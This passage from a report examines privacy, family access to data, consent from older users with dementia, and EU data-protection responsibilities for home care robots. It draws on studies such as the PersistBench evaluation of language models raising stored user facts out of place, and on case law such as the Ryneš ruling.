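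The clause can be read in two ways. If the words about identifying a contact apply to the whole list, only people the user has chosen qualify. If they apply only to "any other person", a son who drives his mother to the clinic or pays for her care could qualify without her naming him. Even on the narrower reading, the user gives permission once, when she names a contact, not for each disclosure. The policy separately allows the company to share personal information, with or without notifying her, in an emergency or when it believes in good faith that sharing will help protect someone's safety.

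The company may do less than these clauses allow, and the robot may well ask every time. Under the policy, a user can request a list of certain disclosures from the previous six years, which would help her find out what the company has shared. She can also ask for tighter limits on sharing, but in most cases the company can refuse.

### Why a daughter may not be told what a doctor is told

Older people are often warier of sharing health information with family than with people they know less well, though designers might assume the opposite. Suppose a woman has been drinking more since her husband died. If she tells her doctor, he can check whether alcohol is interacting with her tablets, he owes her confidentiality, and his interest mostly ends when she leaves the surgery. If she tells her daughter, the daughter may start ringing three times a day, take away the car keys or bring up a care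 home. She may also begin to treat her mother as someone to be managed, which the mother may dread more than any practical consequence.

People also keep things from their children out of kindness, such as a biopsy result in the week of a wedding. Others have reason to fear a relative who bullies them or wants their money. People may also tell their family things they hide from their doctor. For example, a mother may admit to her daughter that she has stopped taking her statins but let the doctor believe she still takes them.

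In one study described in *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (Larubbio, Grba and Freed, 2025), older people saw AI assistants as a way to get help with drug use, sex, isolation and dementia, which they might be uncomfortable discussing with doctors, relatives or friends. They also suggested that an assistant should share data only with those who need to know.

An app that gives one close relative the fullest view is poorly designed. It ranks people by closeness, but what a user wants to share depends on the subject and on what the recipient is likely to do about it. A better setting would let her choose who sees each type of data. For example, she could share sleep data with her daughter, share falls with her doctor, and keep her alcohol use private. But few people of any age will work through a grid of twenty choices.

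### Contextual integrity and three hard cases

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared. *Say Something Else* (2026) contrasts this with privacy as secrecy and privacy as control. For example, a patient's test results are not secret, because nurses and laboratory staff see them, and she does not control each step. Her privacy is still intact as long as staff share them only in the ways people expect in medicine.

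*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) lists five parts of such a norm: the type of information, its sender, its recipient, its subject, and the transmission principle, which sets the terms for sharing the information, such as "in confidence". Changing one part can turn an acceptable flow of information into a violation. The table applies these parts to three cases.

| | A grandson's addiction | A fall the user wants hidden | A diagnosis spoken before a visitor |
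|---|---|---|---|
| Type of information | A relative's health | An accident, perhaps a symptom | The user's health |
| Subject | The grandson | The user | The user |
| Sender | His grandmother | The user or the robot's sensors | The robot |
| Expected recipient | The robot alone | Nobody, or her doctor | The user alone |
| Unwanted recipient | The company's staff, or the grandson's mother | Her daughter | The visitor |
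| Transmission principle | In confidence | Whatever she agreed about alerts | A private reminder |

A grandson tells his grandmother about his addiction in confidence, and she tells the robot because she is frightened for him. Whether she has broken his confidence depends on what the robot resembles. Families commonly accept that someone with a painful secret may write it in a diary or tell one discreet friend, but the robot keeps a transcript that staff can read. It is easier to judge what happens if the robot then tells the grandson's mother that Grandma is low because she is worried about his drug use. The robot has passed his secret to perhaps the last person he would have told. If it said only "Your mother seems low this week", she would have a reason to ring without learning about the addiction.

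When an older woman is on the floor after a fall, nearly everyone accepts that a witness should call for help. If she fell yesterday, got up and carried on with her day, the fall is part of her medical history, and she would normally decide who hears of it. If she had earlier asked the robot to tell her daughter about any fall but now wants this one kept private, she is asking for an exception to a transmission principle, a rule about when information may be passed on.

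Zhong and Schmiedel summarise research in which Kim and colleagues asked carers and medical staff about a bathroom camera that detects falls. The medical staff would respect an older person's request to stop filming, while the carers saw watching as part of their duty, even if it somewhat compromised the person's dignity. Kim and colleagues then designed software that analyses joint positions instead of storing pictures. This makes the monitoring less intrusive but doesn't settle who should receive the information.

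Withholding an alert can also mislead family members. A daughter who expects an alert after every fall will take the absence of alerts as good news. If the robot leaves out even one fall at her mother's request, a day without an alert no longer reliably means a day without a fall. It would be more honest to let the mother switch off fall alerts altogether and to show the daughter that they are off. The daughter would then know that her mother has chosen privacy, which may start an argument, but she would not be falsely reassured.

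If a care robot announces that it is time for the user's donepezil, a dementia drug, while a neighbour is sitting beside her, it can reveal her diagnosis. This clearly violates her privacy, but encryption would not have prevented it because no stored data has leaked. ElliQ's maker covers this situation in its code of ethics. Berlinger and colleagues explain that ElliQ should not discuss medication or medical details when the user has a guest, and that it should be aware of who is present.

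However, a robot has to sense a guest to know that one is present, and it may need to analyse the guest's face or voice to tell him from its user. Protecting the user's privacy then reduces her visitor's. More simply, the robot could always use neutral words such as "it's four o'clock, time for your usual", or put the name of the drug on the screen, or the user could tell it that she has company. Each of these works less well for someone with a poor memory, who may not know what "your usual" means or remember to warn the robot.

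The theory works well on the third case because the norms around medical information are old and widely shared. It helps less with the grandson, because companion robots are too new to have settled norms, and the answer depends on whether one compares the robot to a diary, a friend or a nurse. People also disagree about what counts as a violation, as *Say Something Else* notes, so a maker cannot settle the matter with one fixed filter. Established norms can also be unfair. In some families, everyone expects a frail mother to have no secrets from her children, though she alone may object.

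Some safeguards that reassure users elsewhere do little within a family. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* reports a study by Tran and colleagues of 300 ChatGPT users, in which safeguards such as anonymisation affected participants' judgements more than the recipient's trustworthiness did. Anonymising a care robot's alert to a daughter would not hide whom it is about, because she knows whose robot it is.

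### When the robot tells the wrong person

Participants in the Stockholm workshops pointed out that someone could learn what a resident had told a robot simply by asking it. One imagined a robot in a retirement home that had just been with a resident called Karin, and another person asking it, "what did she say then?" A woman said it would be very strange to tell the robot about your whole life and then have someone else get access to what you had said. Another said that without some protection you would have to "censor yourself all the time". Irfan and colleagues report that the groups suggested a password and a robot that senses who is speaking, a safeguard discussed under data protection and storage below. Participants also wanted to be able to delete things they had said, including about difficulties with relatives.

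In a private home, someone could get information from the robot without a break-in. A daughter who arrives while her mother is asleep could ask it how Mum has been, and a friendly machine might answer. The groups wanted a robot that was loyal to its owner and that others could not question, but they also wanted it to remember what guests say over cards. These wishes fit together awkwardly, because a guest has the same reason to fear the owner's questions to the robot as Karin has to fear her neighbour's.

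A robot can also disclose stored information without being asked. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how often language models bring stored facts into conversations where they don't belong. They gave each of 18 models a question and a list of facts about a user, usually about ten. In 200 of the 500 test cases, facts from other parts of the user's life were irrelevant to the question, so a good answer would leave them out. Another 200 tested whether stored facts made the model too ready to agree with the user, and the remaining 100 tested whether it used a stored fact when it should.

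A second language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for inappropriate influence from the stored facts, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure. Each model answered every question three times and failed the case if any of its answers failed. On the 200 cases about misplaced facts, the median failure rate was 53%. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed 4% of them, and the worst, a version of Qwen3, failed 91%.

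The 53% failure rate counts a case as failed if any of its three answers fails, so the rate for a single answer can be lower. For a model that scores 53%, the single-answer rate is between about 22%, if all the cases are equally hard, and 53%, if the model always fails some cases and never fails the others. The researchers also searched for combinations of facts and questions that caused trouble. Replacing the stored facts with those from other cases cut failures to between a half and a twelfth of their original level. The figure therefore measures performance on hard cases and does not predict how often a robot will make such mistakes in a normal week. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

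Models sometimes applied the user's characteristics to another person in the question, an error that directly concerns relatives. They failed about 45% of the cases of this type. If a user with a history of depression asks why her sister is always tired, the model might answer as though the sister were depressed.

The problem persists because attempts to fix it also make the system more likely to leave out memories it needs. Pulipaka and colleagues tried passing on only memories that were similar enough in meaning to the question, the kind of search that robot memory often uses. At the strictest setting, misplaced facts fell from 50% of cases to none, but failures to use a needed memory rose from 20% to 97%. Having a second language model choose the memories cut misplaced facts from 50% to 31%, while failures to use a needed memory rose from 19% to 27%.

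PersistBench is a text benchmark that tests language models, a component robots share with chatbots. It shows that putting a fact in front of a model creates some risk that the model will mention it unprompted, and that the choice of model makes a large difference. A family buying a robot usually can't see which model is inside. The benchmark does not test disclosure to other people, because every answer went to the user whose data it was. An irrelevant reference to an older woman's bankruptcy is awkward on a screen she reads alone, but if a robot says it aloud at her birthday lunch, everyone at the table learns about it. The benchmark also does not cover the layers around the model, such as ElliQ's fixed rules, or a robot's ability to notice that someone has come in. Measuring these effects would require testing whole robots in rooms with visitors.

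### The case for family access, and the replies

One argument for letting relatives see some of the data is safety. An older person who lives alone may not notice that she is eating less or sleeping badly, and a daughter who lives far away cannot notice either, but a robot that is there every day can detect these changes. The case is weaker for sudden emergencies than advertisements may suggest. Intuition Robotics states that ElliQ is not an emergency device and tells users to call 911, although the robot can notify the primary contact about less urgent events. It contributes to safety mainly by detecting gradual changes.

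Relief for carers is the other main argument. The 20 people interviewed for *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* (AboJabel and Abo-Rass, 2025) spent an average of 27 hours a week caring for a parent. Intuition Robotics says ElliQ can give carers peace of mind between visits. AboJabel and Abo-Rass also describe some independent evidence from an experiment in China with 27 family carers of people with cognitive decline. Over six weeks, the 19 whose relatives had a robot reported less strain as carers than the eight in the comparison group. But the robot also kept the relatives company, entertained them and gave them reminders, so the carers may have felt better because their relatives were occupied, not because they themselves had more information. The comparison group was also small.

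A robot can also relieve the children without benefiting the parent. A daughter in the Israeli study said of an imagined family with a robot that it helped the children and not their mother. Others predicted that children who could rely on a robot would visit less. Eighteen of the 20 participants rejected robot care outright, mainly because they felt a moral duty to look after their parents in person. They were reacting to a description of a robot more capable than any on sale, and views may differ in other cultures. Participants spoke favourably of sensors, so their objection was not to monitoring itself. They feared that technology would replace visits, and an app that reassures the children could have that effect even without a robot arm.

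Family access can also make the robot's information less reliable. A user who learns that her daughter reads about her moods may start telling the robot that she is fine. The daughter then gets cheerful reports, the doctor gets a false history, and the older person no longer confides in the robot. In the nursing-home study, one resident trusted that anything told to the robot would remain confidential. Care workers generally agreed, but made an exception for residents' physical and psychological condition, which covers most of what a resident might want to keep private. Zhong and Schmiedel warn that residents could come to feel that staff were watching them through the robot.

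Not all older people want their records closed to others. Larubbio and colleagues describe a study in which Chang and colleagues showed older adults storyboards of an assistant sharing information within a care network. Participants wanted the assistant to preserve their control for as long as possible and to share more if their health declined. This is sensible, but someone has to decide when the decline has begun. Relying on the robot's own score would mean opening the record on an uncertain inference, while leaving the decision to the daughter would give her control over her own access.

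A narrower kind of alert would avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes one in which a user nominates someone who may be notified if the user appears to have discussed suicide in a way that indicates a serious safety concern. The notification gives that reason, but the contact does not see the conversation. A care robot could similarly send a daughter the message "please ring your mother today" without saying why. The daughter would find it harder to judge how urgent the matter was and would certainly ask what had happened, but her mother could decide how much to tell her.

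## Consent from users who are lonely, dependent or have dementia

An older person can decide what her family sees only if she understands the choice and is free to make it. Companies and welfare offices usually treat her consent, given by a signature or a tap on a screen, as proof of both. But many people who receive care robots are lonely, depend on the office that supplies the robot, or have a failing memory, and any of these can make their consent weaker evidence that they understood the choice and made it freely.

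### What makes consent valid

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", as quoted in sstlaw.lu's *Data Protection*. Article 7 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR's official text, requires the controller to be able to show that the person agreed. It also requires a request for consent inside a longer document to stand out from the rest. Organisations can sometimes rely on legal grounds other than consent, which the next section covers. ElliQ is sold only in the United States, so for it this standard is a benchmark rather than a legal requirement.

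According to the law firm Bird & Bird, a person giving informed consent must know at least who the controller is and what it intends to do with the data. Even if a long policy states both, the user may not take them in. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* calls for more, including an explanation of what the robot can do and what risks it poses. Some of this is hard to explain to anyone. *Informed consent in dementia research* gives the example of data that researchers later use to build an AI tool unrelated to the original study. Intuition Robotics promises in its code of ethics to "always make sure the user truly understands what they are consenting to", but Berlinger and colleagues do not describe how the company checks this. A simple check would be to ask the user to say in her own words who will see her answers about sleep.

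Consent must also be specific, so agreeing to one purpose does not cover another. *Domestication as Stabilisation* (Bavngaard, Lund and Rasmussen, 2025) describes 12 pairs of older people and relatives in Oslo who were trying out Komp. Komp is a screen for family photographs and video calls, not a robot, and homecare services provided it free. One user, a frail man in his nineties called Henry, said it eased his loneliness. His wife and son began using its video calls to check whether he had eaten and taken his medicine. Henry went along with this, which is weaker than agreeing to it beforehand. A robot's maker can make a similar change through a software update, for example by starting to assess balance with a camera that previously detected movement.

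Consent must be "unambiguous", so simply using a robot does not usually count as consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, interprets this requirement in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). ComplexDiscovery reports that the board does not accept scrolling or swiping through a web page as consent. Saying "good morning" to a robot is a deliberate act, but it does not express agreement to a privacy policy.

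Whether consent is freely given depends partly on who asks for it. Suppose a welfare office offers a lonely man a talking doll that reports on his sleep and meals, and the same office decides how many hours of home help he gets. He may agree because he wants the doll or because he is afraid of seeming difficult, and the office cannot easily tell which. The GDPR's preamble treats consent given to a public authority as unlikely to be free when there is a clear imbalance of power. Palmier, Rigaud and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, reviewed 25 publications on robots and similar systems that coach older people about their health. They describe a concern that people may have to accept a device to receive other aids or subsidies. An office could reduce the pressure by promising in writing that refusal will not affect home help, and by having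 someone from outside the office ask for consent.

Users who rely on a robot for company also lose more by refusing consent. The European Commission illustrates what it calls "tied consent" with a film service that asks for customers' political beliefs, which they may think they have to provide to get the films. A companion robot may need yesterday's conversation to continue it today, but it does not need to use that conversation for advertising. If a user has to accept both uses or lose the robot, her consent to the advertising is not freely given. The maker cannot defend this by pointing to a rival robot with better terms because, according to datenrecht.ch, the EDPB considers only whether the person can get the particular service she wants.

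Finally, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Bird & Bird explain that in practice this means at least offering the same channel, so a user who agreed by tapping the robot's screen should not have to write a letter to withdraw. Hardware can make refusal difficult too. Komp answers video calls automatically after a ten-second countdown, and the user can decline only by switching it off. Alva, a wheelchair user in the Oslo study, could not reach it in time. Attachment is a less visible obstacle, and it makes withdrawal harder the better the robot does its job. By withdrawing after a year, a user may lose a companion rather than the gadget she could have refused in the first week.

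### Capacity, support and assent

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it has to be made. In England and Wales, the test under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 is whether a person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. Someone may have capacity for a simple decision but not for a complicated one. A woman with moderate dementia may well understand that the robot will remind her to drink water, but not that a company will analyse her voice for signs of decline.

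A diagnosis of dementia does not determine whether a person can consent. *Implications of Public Disclosure of Personal Information in a Mobile Alert App* recommends assessing capacity when the person is least confused, because attention and memory fluctuate, and seeking consent again as the condition progresses. A woman with dementia interviewed for *A balancing act* said she had too often seen people like her treated as if "they can't think for themselves". Liedo (2024), in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, uses the term "masked ageism" for well-meant treatment of this kind, such as assuming that all older people need protective supervision.

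When a user cannot decide alone, there are several ways to involve her.

| | Who decides | Example with a care robot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The user, who has capacity | She agrees that the camera may look for signs of unsteadiness | Her understanding may fade while the camera stays on |
| Supported decision | The user, with help | A friend shows her what the camera sees and explains the options one at a time | The helper may steer her |
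| Assent | Someone else authorises the use, and the user, who lacks full capacity, shows that she is willing | She chats happily with the robot and does not avoid it | Willingness is easy to misread, and it is not legally consent |
| Decision by a legal representative | A person with legal authority to act for her | Her attorney has the camera switched off | The representative may want the data |

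The rules on who can make decisions for another person differ between countries, but a daughter does not have legal authority over every decision just because she is the next of kin. Authority over money may not extend to decisions about health or care.

Researchers who take technology into the homes of people with dementia often combine these approaches. *Co-STAR* (2026) recruited nine people with dementia, with help from memory clinics and living centres, who could consent to having a therapy robot at home for a week. Where applicable, a spouse or partner also consented. In the pilot described in *A Dashboard for Managing an Ecosystem and People With Dementia*, the wishes of the person with dementia took precedence over the family's, and researchers monitored consent throughout. *Use of dementia care technologies to increase engagement*, a study on a hospital dementia ward, asked only for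 verbal assent, which an assistant judged from patients' words, faces and body language. All of these projects had staff who could watch for a change of mind, which is usually not the case when a commercial robot is used in a private home.

The Oslo study shows that people with dementia may sign a consent form but not understand the research a few weeks later. Its four participants with dementia signed their own forms, and the health professionals who recruited them considered them able to do so. When the researcher came back for the interviews, some took him for a technician or for Komp's inventor. Bavngaard and colleagues doubted whether their consent was fully informed, but did not exclude them. They invited a close relative to sit in and went through the interview questions with participants beforehand.

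Behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. Maude, a participant in her early nineties with advanced dementia, kept pulling out Komp's power cord, and her daughter kept plugging it back in. Maude might have been refusing the device, but she had done something similar to her digital clock, so she may just have been unplugging things. After five months she left Komp plugged in and enjoyed the photographs. She would have missed this if her daughter had given up the first time Maude unplugged it. But if a relative always plugs the device back in, the person has no way to refuse it. A reasonable compromise would be to leave it off for a few days, offer it again and stop if the person keeps refusing.

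### A camera accepted in January

Suppose Nora, who is 84 and lives alone, gets a robot in January. She understands that it uses a camera to check how steadily she walks and reports any change to her son, and she agrees to both. In October she asks who is looking at her through the camera lens and hangs a tea towel over it.

Somebody has to notice this before anything can change. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) points out that private homes have no formal staff and often go a long time between visits. The scheme that supplied the robot should therefore set dates in January for asking Nora again. It should also ask her again after events such as a hospital stay or a software update that changes what the camera does. The robot could test her understanding itself, but that would amount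 to a cognitive assessment, which would need her consent.

One confused afternoon does not show that Nora has lost capacity. An infection or a new medicine could explain it, so someone she trusts should try again on a better day, show her the camera's picture and ask what she thinks it is for. That person should also ask about the reminders separately. Nora may still understand and want them, and her confusion about the camera is no reason to take them away.

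If she still cannot understand the camera, it is debatable whether her January consent is still valid. The GDPR sets no expiry date, so the supplier could argue that her consent stands until she withdraws it. But the right to withdraw protects only someone who knows there is something to withdraw from. Her January agreement is better used as evidence of what she wanted. If she said then, "Leave it on even if I forget, because I'm terrified of lying on the floor", that should count for a lot, and for much more than a ticked box. In their review, Palmier and colleagues recommend advance directives for this reason, along with naming a proxy and regularly reminding users what the technology does.

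Even a clear instruction from January does not settle everything, because the camera now frightens Nora in her own living room. *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence in Long-Term Wearable Research on Dementia* reports a warning that people who forget why they are being monitored can become anxious and agitated, and may disable or destroy the equipment. Nora originally wanted to be safe from falls, so her legal representative should look for a way to protect her that she does not mind, such as a motion sensor or an alarm pendant. If her son is the representative, he should remember that he also receives the alerts.

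On these facts, the camera should go off and the reminders should stay. The case for the camera would be stronger if Nora had fallen several times and nothing else had worked, but even then the camera could cover a single room, and someone should keep checking how she reacts to it. Liedo goes further and argues that a person who loses capacity is no longer a suitable user for this type of robot. That is a clear rule for ROB-IN, the robot she analyses, which its developers intend for people who are not dependent. For Nora, the rule would also remove the reminders and the company, perhaps when she needs them most.

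If consent were withdrawn, the recordings from the months before would still exist. Withdrawing consent does not make earlier use unlawful, and nobody can say exactly when Nora stopped understanding what the camera was doing.

### Does accepting a robot mean not caring about privacy?

Many people find it natural to infer, as the product manager did, that buyers of robots with cameras care less about privacy. This inference assumes that the buyer knew what the robot would collect, that she could easily have refused and that people who accept something under those conditions do not mind it. If these assumptions hold, few customers would need detailed privacy settings.

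From January to November 2023, Green, Dao and colleagues ran an online survey about robots for people with dementia (*Social robot design preferences as reported by stakeholders*, 2026). Of the 216 people who started it, 116 finished. The table shows respondents' views on data capture, including skeletal tracking, which follows the positions of a person's joints.

| Group | People | Data capture the group accepted | What some or all of the group also stressed |
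|---|---|---|---|
| People with dementia | 11 | Skeletal and infrared tracking; keeping data for safety and personalisation | Consent; detecting elder abuse |
| Informal carers | 90 | Skeletal and infrared tracking; keeping data for safety and personalisation | Consent; checks on paid carers; data for medical staff |
| Formal carers | 11 | Skeletal and infrared tracking; keeping data for personalisation | Privacy and the right to consent |
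| Healthcare providers | 4 | Skeletal and infrared tracking; keeping data in general | Privacy and the right to consent; monitoring someone regardless of the risk of self-injury was only borderline acceptable |

Both groups of carers also rated face recognition that detects pain as important. These ratings were about eight times more likely if the two groups agreed than if they differed (Bayes factor 0.128). People with dementia, whose faces the robot would read, answered on a simpler scale, so the comparison leaves them out.

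Green and colleagues call the attitudes "surprisingly permissive" and note that acceptance was greater when data collection had a clear, beneficial purpose. But they give no counts for each group's answers about data, and only 11 respondents had dementia. They recruited partly through social media and research platforms, which may have attracted people who like technology. The contrast they draw with more cautious healthcare providers rests on four people. Some of the enthusiasm was also for monitoring other people. One person with dementia wanted recordings that could reveal elder abuse, and one informal carer wanted spot checks on paid staff in care homes, but neither wish shows that a person would like to be filmed at home.

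The weakest part of the product manager's inference is the assumption that users know what they have accepted. A user who accepts a robot without knowing that it is recording may still object to being recorded. Palmier and colleagues give the example of an animal-shaped robot that can keep recording after its user has put it to "sleep". They also report that vulnerable people may forget that they are being monitored and reveal something personal.

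Refusing may also have drawbacks. According to research cited in the same review, people are increasingly willing to tolerate intrusions on their privacy so that they can stay at home. If a woman accepts a camera to avoid moving to a care home, her choice shows how much she wants to stay at home but reveals little about how she feels about the camera. Others accept a device to please someone. Haakon, a man in his early nineties in the Oslo study, found no use for Komp but decided to keep it, saying that "it's really for the daughters".

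People who accept data collection may still mind it. Researchers use the term "privacy paradox" for the gap between the concern people express about privacy and what they then do. The concern may be shallow, in which case behaviour is the better guide. Or people may sincerely dislike the data collection but want the service more, or see no point in resisting. *Is it always watching?* (Bell, Kwesi and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of resignation in interviews with 19 American adults about home robots. One participant called what technology companies know about her "terrifying", but also thought it part of the "social contract" with them.

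Older people's stated wishes fit the second reading better. Xi and Oehlberg's participants, for example, wanted to help set a robot's privacy rules. In the nursing-home study, *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, participants put privacy ahead of personalised conversation, partly because they feared data breaches and did not trust the robot's abilities. Households that accept a robot may still be less worried on average than those that refuse one. If so, many users would probably leave the privacy settings alone, but that would not justify withholding them from people who would use them.

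### Does a friendly robot lead people to say more?

A user can understand a robot's policy and still tell the robot more than she meant to. A few of Bell and colleagues' participants worried about this for older relatives. One said older people "don't always know when they're being swindled".

These interviews are evidence of younger adults' fears rather than older users' behaviour. The participants were 46 on average, and none was over 64. All owned a smart home device and had used an AI chatbot, and the researchers described a robot with features taken from five products on sale. Most felt comfortable buying one for an older relative, though about half worried that the relative would find it hard to use. Most also had little or no concern about having a robot themselves. The interviews cannot show whether participants were right that older people are more easily influenced or were making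 the kind of assumption that Liedo calls masked ageism.

Experiments with older adults are scarce. In the most relevant one, Igarashi, Nihei and colleagues placed a small talking robot, Papero-i, in the homes of seven people over 60 in Kamakura, Japan (*Eliciting a User's Preferences by the Self-Disclosure of Socially Assistive Robots*, 2022). For the first ten days, the robot gave only reminders, ten a day. For the next ten, it also told the user something about itself once a day, asked a question and prompted the user to answer.

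| Average per person over ten days | Reminders only | With the robot talking about itself |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 5.7 | 10.6 |
| Total time interacting | 113 seconds | 256 seconds |
| Emotionally positive words | 6.7 | 19.7 |
| Emotionally negative words | 5.7 | 17.9 |

The increases in interactions and time are about 1.6 and 1.8 times the standard deviation between people, where 0.8 already counts as large. But these estimates are very uncertain because the study had only seven people. The chatty phase always came second, and there was no comparison group. The robot also asked ten more questions in that phase, so people may have talked more just because they had more to answer. Even then they talked for less than half a minute a day. Igarashi and colleagues did not measure whether anyone revealed anything sensitive. Four of the seven people disliked some of the topics, such as first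 love.

Experiments that were not specifically about older people have had mixed results. In *A Robot That Listens* (2025), people disclosed more, and more deeply, to a robot that listened actively, but rated their closeness to it at only about 2 out of 7. This suggests that a robot can get people to open up without their feeling close to it. But in *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), people working on a task with a robot that did not look human disclosed less when the robot shared more about itself.

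How long a person has been using a robot may affect how much they disclose more than the robot's manner does. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* describes an earlier online experiment in which people talked to a robot ten times over five weeks and disclosed more as the sessions went on. The same researchers also found that people told a human more than they told a humanoid robot. A lonely user may not have a human to talk to, and none of these experiments tested what happens when the robot is the only listener.

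There is too little evidence to say how much a robot's friendly manner increases what older people reveal, or whether dementia makes a difference. Makers still have reason to be careful, because what a user says can be used for purposes she did not have in mind. Igarashi and colleagues suggest that researchers could use such conversations to estimate a user's mental state remotely or to identify topics that interest the user. Consent to a robot that gives reminders and makes small talk would not cover either of these new purposes.

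## Who is responsible under European data-protection law

A maker that starts to analyse small talk for signs of depression needs a lawful reason, and must tell the people concerned and deal with their objections. The GDPR places these duties mainly on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data, and only partly on its processors. How the robot came into the home largely determines which organisation is the controller. The GDPR also applies to makers outside Europe if they offer their robots to people in the EU.

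### The roles in three set-ups

The roles depend on who actually makes the decisions. De Conca (2020), in *Between a rock and a hard place*, explains that naming a company as controller has no effect if the company cannot decide the purposes or means of processing. Anyone who decides the purposes is a controller, while someone who decides only the means is a controller only if they decide essential points, such as which data to collect and how long to keep it.

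Parties that decide together why and how personal data is processed are joint controllers. The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose rulings on EU law bind national courts, interprets this broadly. In 2018 it held that a German academy with a Facebook page was a joint controller with Facebook for data about the page's visitors, even though the academy had no access to that data. Joint controllers have to agree on who handles which duty, but the people whose data is processed can enforce their rights against any of them.

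| Set-up | Controller | Possible joint controller | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user buys the robot | The maker, for what happens on its servers | Usually nobody | Cloud host, speech-recognition supplier |
| A care provider supplies it | The care provider, for the reminders and reports it orders; the maker, for its own product development | The maker, if both decide on a purpose together, such as a fall-risk score that both use | The maker, while it follows the provider's instructions; its suppliers |
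| A daughter administers it and reads its reports | The maker | The daughter, if her use goes beyond family life | Cloud host, speech-recognition supplier |

When a private individual buys a care robot, the maker is usually the controller under the GDPR. CMS's *Data protection and Physical AI*, a law firm's guide to robots, explains that the maker cannot usually be a processor, because a processor must act for a controller and a private user is normally exempt from the GDPR. This differs from a firm renting cloud storage, where the firm is the controller and the cloud company is its processor.

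A robot that keeps everything on its own disk is a harder case, because the maker may never receive any data. Chen, Edwards and colleagues point out in *Who is responsible for data processing in smart homes?* that under CJEU case law someone can be a controller without having access to the data. The developer of an offline robot might therefore count as a controller but be unable to give anyone a copy of their data.

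The closest official guidance on robots supplied by care providers is the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021). In one example, a bank lets customers manage their accounts through a voice assistant. The bank is the controller and the assistant's designer is its processor, but if the designer also uses the data to improve its speech recognition, it becomes a controller for that purpose. Like the bank, a home-care provider whose robot asks clients about pain and reports the answers to nurses is a controller. A maker that trains its software on the recordings, as Hyodol does in South Korea, would be a controller for the training. The client would then have to deal with two organisations, and a request to one would not automatically reach the other.

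The care provider also has duties to its own staff. A robot that records when a paid carer arrives and leaves can be used to monitor her work. CMS explains that an employer in Germany needs to involve the works council before introducing equipment suited to such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't plan to use it that way.

A daughter who administers the robot may choose its questions and read the answers. She does this for her own purpose, to check on her mother, so she could well be a joint controller with the maker. Whether she has any duties then depends on the household exemption.

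### The household exemption and the Ryneš ruling

Under Article 2(2)(c), the GDPR does not apply when a natural person processes data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". According to the preamble, the activity must have no connection to professional or commercial activity, and could include writing letters, keeping address lists and social networking.

The exemption for private use dates from when ordinary people were acquiring computers. Van de Sloot (2023), in *Home is where the heart is*, traces it to the European Commission's first proposal for a data-protection law in 1990, which gave the example of an electronic diary. The Commission reasoned that private use was unlikely to invade anyone's privacy, and that a law meant to protect private life should not itself intrude on it. If the GDPR applied to diaries, everyone mentioned in one could ask to see the entries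 about them.

The leading case concerns a Czech homeowner, František Ryneš. After several attacks on his house, he installed a camera that filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. In October 2007 someone broke a window, and the recording helped the police identify two suspects. One of them questioned whether the camera was legal, and the Czech data-protection office fined Ryneš for filming people without their consent or knowledge.

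The CJEU ruled in 2014 that the household exemption did not cover Ryneš's camera. The judges read the exemption narrowly and stressed the word "purely" in their judgment, which is reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-212/13, Ryneš*. A camera that covers even part of a public space points outwards from the owner's private setting. Letters and address books remain exempt even if they touch on other people's private lives. Losing the exemption did not in itself make the filming unlawful. National courts could still take account of Ryneš's legitimate interest in protecting his family and property, according to the CJEU's press release *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014).

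A tabletop robot in a living room seems to be exempt, but a mobile robot may not be if its camera films the shared stairwell whenever the front door opens. De Conca raises the same problem with microphones that pick up neighbours. Even a purely indoor camera is not certain to be exempt. Chen and colleagues noted in 2020 that the Court had not decided that point and had never accepted anyone's claim to the exemption.

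The daughter is probably exempt while she reads the reports and discusses them with her brother, even if she does not live with her mother. The ruling limited the exemption to the personal or household setting "of the person processing the data", and her mother's kitchen is not her household if they live apart. But the exemption covers personal *or* household activities, and checking on a parent is a personal activity. The explanatory report to the updated Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data-protection treaty, also treats sharing within a family as part of the private sphere. The daughter would probably lose the exemption by posting clips publicly, and her position would be doubtful if an agency paid her to care for her mother.

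### Do owners of home devices become controllers?

Lawyers disagree about how far these rulings apply to ordinary homes. Chen and colleagues see joint control widening and the exemption shrinking. In another case, the Court held that a fashion retailer was a joint controller because the Facebook "Like" button on its website sent visitors' data to Facebook. Chen and colleagues argue that switching on a smart-home device that collects data is technically not very different. They do not welcome the prospect of users becoming joint controllers, since it could deter people from using devices that protect their privacy.

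De Conca accepts that courts could stretch the definition this far but argues that they should not. An owner who asks her smart speaker for a song does not want to process her guests' conversation, which the device picks up for the company's own technical reasons. The owner's only real influence is in buying the device and muting it. It would also be odd to hold her responsible alongside a company whose technology and terms she cannot change.

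De Conca's argument is the better one when a companion robot happens to overhear a visitor, but it is weaker when the owner wants the visitor's data. A daughter who sets up her mother's robot to watch the home help has chosen whom to monitor and why. De Conca considers even accidental recording of household staff a grey area. Deliberate monitoring of someone at work is hard to call purely personal, so the daughter would be wise to act as a controller and at least tell the home help about the camera.

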